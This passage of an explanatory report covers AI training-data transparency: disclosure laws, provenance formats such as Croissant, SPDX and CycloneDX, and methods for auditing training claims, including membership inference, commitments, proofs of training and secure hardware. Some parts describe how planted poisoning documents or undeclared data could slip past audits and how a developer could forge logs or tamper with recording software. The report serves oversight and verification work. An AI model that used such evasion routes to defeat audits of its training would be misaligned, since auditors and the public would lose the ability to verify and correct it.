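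That work includes a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, which will look at best practice on "input transparency", the British term for disclosure of training data. The government is asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. It has not ruled out the duty proposed in the petition, but says any requirement would have to be "workable and proportionate". It gave no date for a decision in its reply.

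These are sensible questions, and AB 2013 shows what can happen when a legislature doesn't answer them. But best practice is voluntary, and companies have less reason to follow it the more they have to hide.

### Reasons as well as contents

Orr's main criticism of both the EU's law and California's is that even a perfect list of everything a developer trained on would not show why the developer chose that data, or what it considered and rejected. The list would let people check what was included, such as whether a writer's book was there or how many pages were in Welsh.

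Outsiders don't know, for example, how web crawlers discover new pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research in which such choices led to too much material from older, well-linked, English-language institutions. A list of domains might show this imbalance, but not whether the developer intended it, noticed it or tried to correct it.

Orr also warns that dataset documentation can mislead. People build datasets by trial and error, then write up the process as a neat series of steps. Readers can't see where anyone could have decided differently, so there seems to be nothing to object to.

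The gaps Orr identifies suggest what a disclosure of decisions would contain. For a crawler, the developer would explain how the program finds pages, which ones it visits first and why. For licensed data, user data and data from paid labellers, the developer would explain how it acquired or labelled the data and how it judged whether the data was suitable. For a filter, the developer would give the rule, the alternatives it tested and the reason for its choice.

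In the earlier example of the strict and gentle biology filters, an inventory of the final dataset would show only which documents survived. A record of the decision would also show that the developer had two filters to choose from, how much harmless biology each removed, and why the developer preferred one. A critic could then argue that the developer had made the wrong trade-off.

A law that required this would be harder to defend in court than AB 2013. According to Hattingh, xAI claims that its strategies and judgments about which datasets to use, and how to use them, are a trade secret. Those are very close to what Orr wants developers to explain. Reasons are also closer to opinions than facts, so the compelled-speech problem would be worse.

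As a compromise, a developer could give its reasons to a regulator or auditor and publish only a summary. Hattingh notes that disclosure to regulators could satisfy some of the public's interest in training data. This would not fully satisfy Orr, because people outside the company still couldn't contest a choice they hadn't seen. Either way, the developer would have to write down its reasons when it made each decision, since an explanation written years later, perhaps after a lawsuit, would be the kind of tidy story Orr distrusts.

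## Records that follow data from source to model

Researchers and standards bodies have designed several kinds of record to show where data came from and what happened to it. The early ones were documents for people to read, while newer formats are meant to let software follow data from one dataset to the next and into a model.

### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions in prose: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it is suitable for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed at about the same time, describe a finished model's intended uses, test results and limitations.

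Many people leave these documents unfinished. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that over 60% of the models and 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face lack a complete card. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, so these figures include many hobby projects and may not reflect how well large companies keep records. But an engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups usually give documentation low priority too, so he had to spend a lot of time explaining things in person.

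Even a complete datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so a reader can't use it to look up a single web page. Software also can't easily use it to trace the earlier datasets from which the dataset was built.

### Croissant

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks, published the current version, 1.1, on 29 January 2026. A Croissant file is a short text file that normally contains none of the data. It must give the dataset's name, description, licence, creator, web address and publication date, and list the files that make up the dataset. It can also give each file's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

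Version 1.1 of Croissant added a standard way to record provenance, using a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The vocabulary's basic terms cover pieces of data, activities such as crawling or filtering, and the people, organisations or programs responsible. Someone can record that one dataset "was derived from" another, or that a file "was generated by" a particular crawl. These statements can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an example record for a file from a web crawl, with the file's address, the time the crawl ended and the name of the organisation that ran it. Another example identifies the person who labelled each image.

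Croissant files can also include conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only", in a form that software can check. A developer whose software ignores the conditions can still download the data, so MLCommons (2026) overstates what the format does when it calls it an "active enforcer of data governance".

About 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons, and the dataset sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML use it. The Open Data Institute in London lists Common Crawl among the new adopters, along with Encord and HumanSignal, which make data-labeling tools.

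Croissant's wide adoption doesn't mean that all 700,000 datasets have a recorded origin, because the format's provenance fields are optional. Sites can also generate Croissant files automatically from the descriptions they already have. If a dataset's card has no information about where the data came from, the generated file won't have it either.

### The Data & Trust Alliance's standards

The Data & Trust Alliance is a nonprofit consortium of large companies, including Walmart, Pfizer and American Express. In November 2023 it proposed eight standards for describing the data that companies buy, share and use. Nicastro (2023), in *AI Transparency*, lists them:

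| Standard | What it records |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Which other datasets went into this one |
| Source | The person, organisation, system or device the data came from |
| Legal rights | The laws that apply, copyright, and any required credits |
| Privacy and protection | Sensitive data, and what the supplier did to protect it |
| Generation date | When someone created the dataset |
| Data type | What kind of data it is and how it is organised |
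| Generation method | How someone produced it, for example by data mining or with sensors |
| Intended use and restrictions | What the data is for, and who should not have it |

IBM helped write the Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards and led the testing. According to IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), it first compared the standards with its own requirements for data used in pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and synthetic data generation. It then asked its developers and researchers to fill in the standards' fields for several kinds of dataset, including commercially licensed data and data containing hate speech.

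IBM reports that it could approve datasets faster, but gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes to its technology and processes contributed. Its advice on wording is more useful. One question in a draft of the standards was whether data had been anonymised, which is partly a legal matter. IBM recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool instead, because a developer can answer that accurately without knowing the law.

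OASIS, a standards organisation, is turning the Alliance's version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard, with backing from companies including Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The committee had only eight voting members in April 2026, according to OASIS (2026). Its first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond. The standard still seems to be a draft. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face model cards now incorporate the Alliance's framework, although this helps only if people fill in the cards.

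### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If someone discovers a security flaw in one component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains that component. A bill of materials for AI extends the idea to models and datasets. If a dataset turned out to contain planted documents, a company could look up which of its models were trained on it.

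The two main formats are SPDX, developed by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and CycloneDX, developed by the security nonprofit OWASP. US federal cybersecurity guidance refers to both formats.

#### SPDX

SPDX has included sections for AI models and datasets, which it calls profiles, since version 3.0 in April 2024. The working group that designed them considered 103 possible fields and settled on 20 for models (five mandatory) and 18 for datasets (six mandatory). Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped write the standard, explain that practitioners had objected to more ambitious drafts because most organisations don't keep such detailed information.

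SPDX's dataset fields include who originated the data, where to download it, how it was collected and processed, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The model fields include the model's type, training method, test results and limitations. SPDX also records relationships, such as which dataset a model was "trained on".

SPDX's *Dataset* requires every dataset to have a "declared" licence, which the supplier states, and a "concluded" licence, which the record's author thinks applies. Recording both would help with the mislabelled datasets described earlier. Someone documenting the pirated books in Books3 could enter MIT as the declared licence and "none" as the concluded one.

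Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX can record 13 of the 14 items that the EU AI Act requires when companies register high-risk AI systems. They did not check it against the training-data summary that the Act requires for general-purpose models. In a pilot at a large multinational software company, SPDX's fields covered everything on the company's own ethics and legal checklists for AI. Both results show that the format has room for the information, but they don't show whether developers will supply it.

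The current version of SPDX is 3.0.1. The first release candidate for 3.1 came out in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updated AI and dataset profiles and closer alignment with the EU AI Act. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release by mid-October. The same page announces Pitloom, a tool that creates SPDX records automatically from model files. That should save work, but a weights file doesn't normally list the training data, so a person would still have to add it.

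#### CycloneDX

CycloneDX is better suited to showing how models descend from one another. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* is for a text-to-speech model. It lists the model it was built on under "ancestors", with links to that model's own records, and identifies the training data in a separate field. CycloneDX also has a "formulation" section that describes how a system was built or trained.

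The standards body Ecma International has adopted CycloneDX as a formal standard. The second edition of its *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) corresponds to CycloneDX 1.7. OWASP published its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* in March 2026.

Both formats are common for ordinary software, but there is much less evidence that companies use them for AI. Neither the EU's template nor California's law requires a bill of materials.

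### One web page, from crawl to model

To see how these formats could work together, suppose a nurse publishes an article about wasp stings on her website. A year later she notices that it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and she wants to know which models trained on it.

In the meantime, a developer has crawled the page, filtered it, merged it into a dataset called WebMix and used WebMix to pretrain Model A. A second company has fine-tuned Model A to make Model B. A third has trained its own Model C on Model A's answers to medical questions. A complete set of records might look like this:

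| Step | Suitable format | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Croissant | The page's address, the date and time, the crawler's operator, and a checksum of the page |
| Filtering | Croissant | "Derived from" the crawled page; the filter's version and settings, the page's quality score, and a new checksum for the cleaned text |
| Merging | Croissant and SPDX | WebMix 2.0, "derived from" the filtered crawl and three other datasets; the address of each page; declared and concluded licences |
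| Pretraining | SPDX | Model A 1.0, "trained on" WebMix 2.0; which pages the developer used, and in what order |
| Fine-tuning | CycloneDX | Model B, with Model A 1.0 as its ancestor; a dataset of 5,000 customer conversations |
| Training on outputs | Croissant and SPDX | A dataset of 100,000 answers, "generated by" Model A 1.0; Model C, "trained on" that dataset |

With all six records, the nurse could search for her page's address and find three models to test, but the chain of records can break at any step.

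The link to the source can first be lost when the crawler stores its results, because crawlers pack many pages into one large file. A record for that file would identify the crawl but not the nurse's page, so the developer has to keep each page's address with its text.

Deduplication can then remove the address even if the developer was careful. Suppose three other websites have copied the article. The developer keeps one of the four copies, perhaps not the nurse's, and deletes the rest. If it doesn't save the addresses of the deleted copies, a search for her website will find nothing, even though Model A trained on the full text of her article.

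A developer that merges datasets can lose much of the information about its sources if it replaces millions of addresses with a short description. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that FineWeb, a large public dataset of web pages, draws on 4 million domains, and that the 10,000 biggest account for only 28% of its pages. A small personal website would almost certainly fall outside the top 10,000. FineWeb preserves information about all its sources by keeping the address of every page. This takes little space, since an address might be 100 bytes long and the text of a page several thousand.

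A record that Model A trained on WebMix doesn't prove that it trained on the nurse's page. Developers often use only part of a dataset, or use some parts several times. To settle the question, the developer would need to log which pages the model processed, as SwaFlow does. That log would show whether the page was used, but not whether it changed Model A's answers about wasp stings, so the nurse would still have to test the model.

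The next gap in the records is between companies. The maker of Model B can document its 5,000 conversations perfectly and name Model A as the ancestor, but it can't describe Model A's training data unless Model A's developer has shared that information. In the SPDX pilot, software that collected public information could fill in only 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

Model C is the hardest to trace. It has its own weights, so its maker might not think of Model A as an ancestor. The only connection is the dataset of answers, and that connection is lost if the maker records the dataset only as "synthetic". The maker may prefer this vague label if Model A's terms forbid using its output to compete. The record also has to give the exact version of Model A, since a model can pass on traits that nobody can see in the answers.

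Someone might also post Model A's advice about wasp stings on a forum. When the next crawler copies the forum, a new chain starts there and omits both Model A and the nurse. None of these formats can fix this, because the person who posted the advice didn't attach a record to it.

The formats can describe nearly every step. The main obstacle is that each company has to fill them in and pass them on, and the formats don't require it to do either. The first four records in the example would all belong to one developer, which could keep them private or show them only to an auditor.

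### Developers who publish their data

Some developers publish the data itself, which gives outsiders much more information than a description would. Two of them, the Swiss team behind Apertus and the French company Pleias, also received some of the AI Accountability Lab's highest grades for their EU summaries.

Good provenance records let a developer honour objections that websites raise after their pages have been crawled. For the first version of Apertus, released in 2025, the Swiss team checked websites' robots.txt files as they stood early that year. If a site had started blocking AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from older crawls too. This was practical only because the data still included web addresses.

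Pleias simplified the problem by choosing data that it could publish. It trained its Pleias 1.0 models on Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens that are either free of copyright or under permissive licences. For its newer models, it generated a synthetic dataset, SYNTH, from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can examine both the source articles and the generated text.

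Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with the trillions of tokens the model trained on. Within seconds, the tool finds long, unusual passages that appear word for word in both and shows the training documents that contain them.

If the nurse's article were in OLMo's training data and the model repeated her sentence about the dose, OLMoTrace could find the article. It would probably miss it if the model gave the same wrong dose in different words. A match also doesn't prove that the answer came from that document, because the model could have learned the same thing from others. The tool is best at finding possible sources for a person to check.

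These projects show that a developer can keep page-level records for a very large dataset and still produce a useful model. The first Apertus models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would put them in the same top size range on the EU's form as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI may have used far more text. But storing an address with each page adds only a few per cent to the size of the data, whether there are a billion pages or a hundred billion, so scale alone is not a good reason to skip the record.

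Frontier developers may not be able to publish as much as the Apertus and Pleias projects, which chose data they could release. To do the same, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to stop training on users' conversations and licensed archives. That could make their models worse, but no open project has shown by how much.

Frontier developers would also have to record data created during training, such as a model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. A useful record would include the tasks, the version of the scoring system and at least a sample of the attempts. Croissant and the bills of materials can describe these once someone has saved them as files, but a company running millions of attempts has to decide in advance what to save.

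OpenAI and Anthropic may already record much of this internally. If they published part of it, outsiders would need a way to verify the records. The same applies to open developers, since publishing a dataset doesn't prove that a model was trained only on that dataset.

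## Checking claims about training data without publishing the data

A developer's public summary of its training data may be false, but frontier developers are unlikely to publish the data itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check claims about the data while keeping it private. Outsiders can test the finished model for traces of particular texts. If the developer cooperates, an auditor can also inspect random samples of the data, or check records and proofs of the training run.

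### Testing the finished model

#### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. The tester usually needs the text and the probability the model gives to each token in it. Training on a text tends to raise those probabilities, so the tester averages them into a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

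Some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is so easy to predict that a model will give it high probabilities whether or not it trained on that particular copy. Stronger tests correct for this with a reference model, ideally one that is identical except that its training data didn't include the text. If the model under test gives the text a much higher probability than the reference model does, it probably trained on that text.

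Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The true-positive rate is the share of texts from the training data that the test correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake.

A test with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100, and the test has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 20 of the 100 works correctly and 99 of the other 9,900 wrongly, so only 17% of the flagged works were in the training data. If the developer had used 5,000 of the works, the same test would flag 1,000 correctly and only 50 wrongly. The publisher therefore can't interpret the result without some idea of how many works the developer used, which is often what the publisher wants to find out.

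For large language models, a true-positive rate of 20% is optimistic. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that developers train on huge datasets only a few times over, so each text leaves little trace. Earlier tests had often seemed to work because researchers compared training texts with other texts from a different period, which a test can tell apart by subject matter.

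*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used much more computation, with over 4,000 reference models trained for it. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of up to about a billion parameters. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared several tests that need less computation on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

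The most carefully controlled experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, one of Ai2's open models, and swapped some new documents into the data. The new documents came from 7,814 matched pairs, with one document from each pair chosen at random for training. Ai2's own version had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the swaps, so it was an almost perfect reference model, better than a real tester would ever have.

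Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once. Adjusting the scores for random noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. Banaei and colleagues also calculated that if only 0.2% of the documents under suspicion had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted test would be false alarms.

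Some types of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. Repetition also made detection easier. The test caught 41% of papers that the model was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A famous novel with copies all over the web should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one. Post-training weakened the evidence only slightly, leaving 89% of the average effect.

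#### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines the weak evidence from many texts to test whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection. The tester scores the suspect collection and a similar collection that the model certainly wasn't trained on, then runs a statistical test for a difference between the scores.

This works much better. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It took 87 pairs with a weaker reference model, a published checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the new training stage.

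Fair comparison texts are hard to find. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the model's training data. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the papers had been used for training, because training on other arXiv papers had made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Testing more papers wouldn't fix this. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) finds a mismatch even between randomly chosen blog posts by a single author and suggests generating artificial texts for the comparison.

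*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with images and estimates what share of a collection a developer used to train a model. The method took about 42.5 minutes on one GPU, while an earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 hours. It was tested only on image generators.

Some commercial services return only text, without token probabilities. For these, *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two sets of reference models, one with the collection and one without, and checks which set the suspect model's answers resemble more. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how far its answers shift, which works only if the developer allows fine-tuning.

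#### Evidence that could convince a court

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests can't provide convincing evidence about a commercial model. Knowing the false-positive rate requires knowing how the same model would behave if the developer had left the text out, and outsiders can't retrain it without that text.

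Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem, because publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign that name a higher probability than the others on the list, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that mention it.

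Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead:

- **Canaries.** Before publishing a page, its owner picks a random string from a long list and hides it in the page. Later, the owner checks how likely the model finds each string on the list. If the model has never seen the hidden string, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. A place in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
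- **Watermarks.** The owner makes small, secret changes to the choice of words throughout a collection. In a test of one such method, *LexiMark* (2025) found that 50 records from the watermarked collection and 50 unused ones were enough for a statistically significant result, even when the model had trained on only 35% of the collection.
- **Extraction.** Someone gets the model to recite a long, distinctive passage that it could hardly produce by chance, as ERNIE did with benchmark questions.

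An owner has to add canaries and watermarks before a crawler visits, so they can't help with books that are already in circulation. A developer's filters might also remove a hidden string. Extraction works only for text the model has memorised.

All the tests in this section look for signs that a developer trained on particular data. A developer accused of using a pirate library wants to prove that it didn't, but a negative result is weak evidence because most texts leave too little trace to detect.

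### Commitments and spot checks

If the developer cooperates, an auditor can check the dataset itself. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. The code is produced by a hash function, like the checksums in Croissant files, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

A spot check could work like this:

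1. The developer splits the dataset into pieces, such as documents, each with a label stating its source. It adds a secret random number to each piece, so that nobody can identify a piece by hashing guesses, and then hashes it.
2. It hashes the resulting codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
3. It publishes the final code.
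4. An auditor picks pieces at random. The developer hands over each one, along with the codes needed to connect it to the published code. For a billion pieces, that means about 30 codes per piece, or roughly a kilobyte.
5. The auditor checks that the codes match and that each piece fits the developer's description.

Hashing the training data takes little compute, even for a frontier developer. Ten trillion tokens of English text take up about 40 terabytes. A single modern processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, so it would finish in about 11 hours.

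#### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the developer has misreported a fraction *f* of the pieces. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, so *k* checks will find at least one misreported piece with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the pieces are misreported, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

| Share of pieces misreported | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
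|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The last row roughly matches the case of the 250 planted documents described earlier. Software could go through three million pieces, but it would also have to recognise the planted ones.

An auditor is more likely to find long documents by picking random tokens than by picking random documents. For example, half a million pirated books would be only 0.05% of a billion documents. But at 100,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.5% of ten trillion tokens, so each pick would be ten times as likely to find one if the auditor picked tokens instead of documents.

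The formula also assumes that the auditor can spot a false label. A pirated copy of a novel may look exactly like a licensed one, so the auditor would need to see the licence too.

#### Why a commitment says nothing about training

A commitment fixes what is in a dataset, but doesn't show that the developer trained the model on it. The developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one, or train on both the clean dataset and a pirate library. It could also train on private data first and the declared data afterwards, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out. In each case, every piece the auditor opened would match the published code. Opening more pieces wouldn't help, because the auditor can only pick from what the developer chose to include.

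An ordinary training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without a disputed item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed that the model's owner can forge one.

A commitment is still useful because it preserves the record. If a developer publishes the code before training, it can't quietly remove an embarrassing source after someone sues. But an auditor needs evidence about the training run to connect the dataset to the model.

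### Proofs about the training run

#### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for checks that needed less computation.

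The developer gives the verifier its training data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The verifier then makes three checks.

The developer has to hash its data before training and use the hash to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one document would change the whole order. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that fits the trained weights.

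Models are temporarily better at predicting data they have just trained on. The verifier tests each checkpoint for this effect, using about 1% of the data the developer says came just before it. If the developer made up the checkpoint, it won't show the effect.

When part of a training run looks suspicious, for example because the weights changed by an unusually large amount, the verifier repeats that part and compares the results. The two results won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some margin.

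Checking the order and memory takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run, not counting any retraining. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the memory effect also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

The method's main weakness is undeclared data, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of a document without knowing the document exists. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of code from GitHub to one stretch of training, the weights changed suspiciously and retraining exposed the addition. But they write that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, because smaller additions could go unnoticed. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash the model's own attempts in advance.

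The verifier also sees all the data and weights, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to allow. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier would then learn only the results.

#### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system designed to also catch undeclared data. Software runs alongside the training program and makes a record each time the model's weights change. Each record contains short fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the update. It also depends on the previous record, so the developer can't remove or replace one without breaking the chain. The software repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

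An outsider can then check whether a particular text was in the training data without receiving the data. A "no" rules out only that exact wording, because a translated or lightly edited copy has a different fingerprint.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. When undeclared data was spread evenly over the training run, the system caught nearly all attempts to add enough to poison a model.

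Undeclared data would be harder to catch if it were concentrated in a few updates. Repeating 1% of all updates would catch at least one affected update about 92% of the time if 250 were affected, but only about 10% of the time if ten were. A frontier developer uses so much data in each update that a few updates could easily contain 250 undeclared documents.

The bigger problem is that the recording software runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer could try to tamper with it. Liu and Sharma scramble the code to make tampering hard, and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the software. That assumption may be good enough for their main purpose, which is to help machine-learning researchers trust each other's results, but it is much riskier to make about a large AI company with billions of dollars at stake.

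#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private information that went into it. To prove how a model was trained, the developer commits to the training data and the model's weights, translates each training step into equations, and generates a proof that the committed data produced the committed weights. A verifier can often check the proof in seconds or less. The developer would have to break the underlying cryptography to fake a proof.

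If the proof covers every step from the random starting weights to the finished model, it also rules out any undeclared data. That makes it the strongest guarantee available, but it is extremely expensive. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. These are some of the costs of later systems, as reported by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*:

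| System | What it trained | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA add-on to a language model, size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA add-ons to language models, 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit also lets auditors request the result of almost any calculation on a developer's data and weights once the developer has committed to them. For example, an auditor might ask how many documents came from a certain website without seeing any of the documents.

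The VeriLoRA figures are the most relevant to large language models. Proving a training step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If pretraining had the same overhead, proving a three-month run on the same hardware would take about 250 years. Using more machines could shorten that time, but the developer would still have to pay for about 1,000 times as much computing. LoRA trains only a small add-on to an existing model, so VeriLoRA proves nothing about the data used to train the original model, which is nearly all of the training data.

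Liang and colleagues report seemingly much better results for their own system: 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These times are sums of separately measured parts of the calculation. More importantly, despite its name, the system proves only how well a finished model scores on questions that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights, not what data the developer used. Such a proof could help with leaked test questions, because the developer can't train the model on the auditor's questions after seeing them.

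*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs also require the verifier to know the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets a remote user check which program is running.

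NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in which the hardware also encrypts data as it moves between chips.

Attestation covers the software loaded at the start, but doesn't by itself show what data that software used. To prove a claim about training data, the developer and auditor would have to agree on a training program that starts from random weights, hashes all the data it reads, and signs the hash of the finished model. The auditor could then check the data hashes against the developer's commitment and the model hash against the released model.

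This should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. With older hardware, which protects only the main processor, training a large model entirely inside the protected area is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead leaves most of the work to an ordinary GPU and has the protected processor repeat random parts of it. Newer GPUs can do the work inside the protected area, but nobody seems to have published an attested training run for a frontier model.

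An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. A developer that found a flaw in the chip or obtained a signing key could produce false reports, which is a real concern when the developer has physical control of the machines.

### Which methods are ready for frontier models?

| Method | What it can show | What the auditor has to trust | Readiness for frontier models |
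|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The developer probably used a certain text | The reference model and threshold | Poor for most single texts |
| Dataset inference | The developer probably used a certain collection | That the comparison texts are truly similar | Possible with good comparison texts, but hard to defend in court |
| Commitments and spot checks | What is in the declared dataset | That false labels are recognisable | Ready, but doesn't link the data to the model |
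| Proof of training data | The declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | That no one has found a way to fool the checks | Tested up to 1 billion parameters |
| Training Witnesses | The same, with a better chance of catching additions | The recording software | Tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The declared data, and nothing else, produced the model | The cryptography | Far too expensive; tested up to 13 billion parameters for LoRA only |
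| Secure hardware | Which program ran and, if the program records it, on what data | The chip's manufacturer and design | Suitable chips exist, but no public frontier training run |

A frontier developer could already combine several of these methods. It could commit to its dataset before training, let an auditor inspect random pieces, record a hash of the data used in each update, and have the auditor repeat some of the updates on secure hardware. This would make it risky to train on a large undeclared dataset, although a small one might still go undetected. Repeating 1% of a $1 billion training run would cost about $10 million, which is expensive but affordable for such a company.

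Proving that a developer didn't use a particular work is still much harder than proving that it did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to prove non-use as a question for future research. Training Witnesses and zero-knowledge proofs now offer ways to do this for small models, but only if the developer sets them up before training begins. For models already released, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, outsiders can test for traces of a work. Any further check depends on which records the developers kept and whom they allow to see them.

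## What a safety certificate needs and which parts are missing

An auditor who had checked every claim about a model's training data would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. Aviation regulators have made similar decisions for almost a century, and their system shows what a safety certificate needs.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. The US regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its system has six parts:

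| Part | How aviation supplies it |
|---|---|
| A defined product and use | A fixed design, with limits on matters such as speed, weight and altitude |
| A pass mark | A maximum probability for catastrophic failures |
| Test methods with known error | Measured failure rates for components, plus ground and flight tests |
| A competent assessor | The FAA, which delegates some of the work to manufacturers' engineers |
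| Surveillance after approval | Inspections and mandatory reports of serious defects |
| Power to withdraw approval | The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type |

The FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the pass mark for aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

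Aircraft engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together, because no manufacturer could test an aircraft for a billion hours. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

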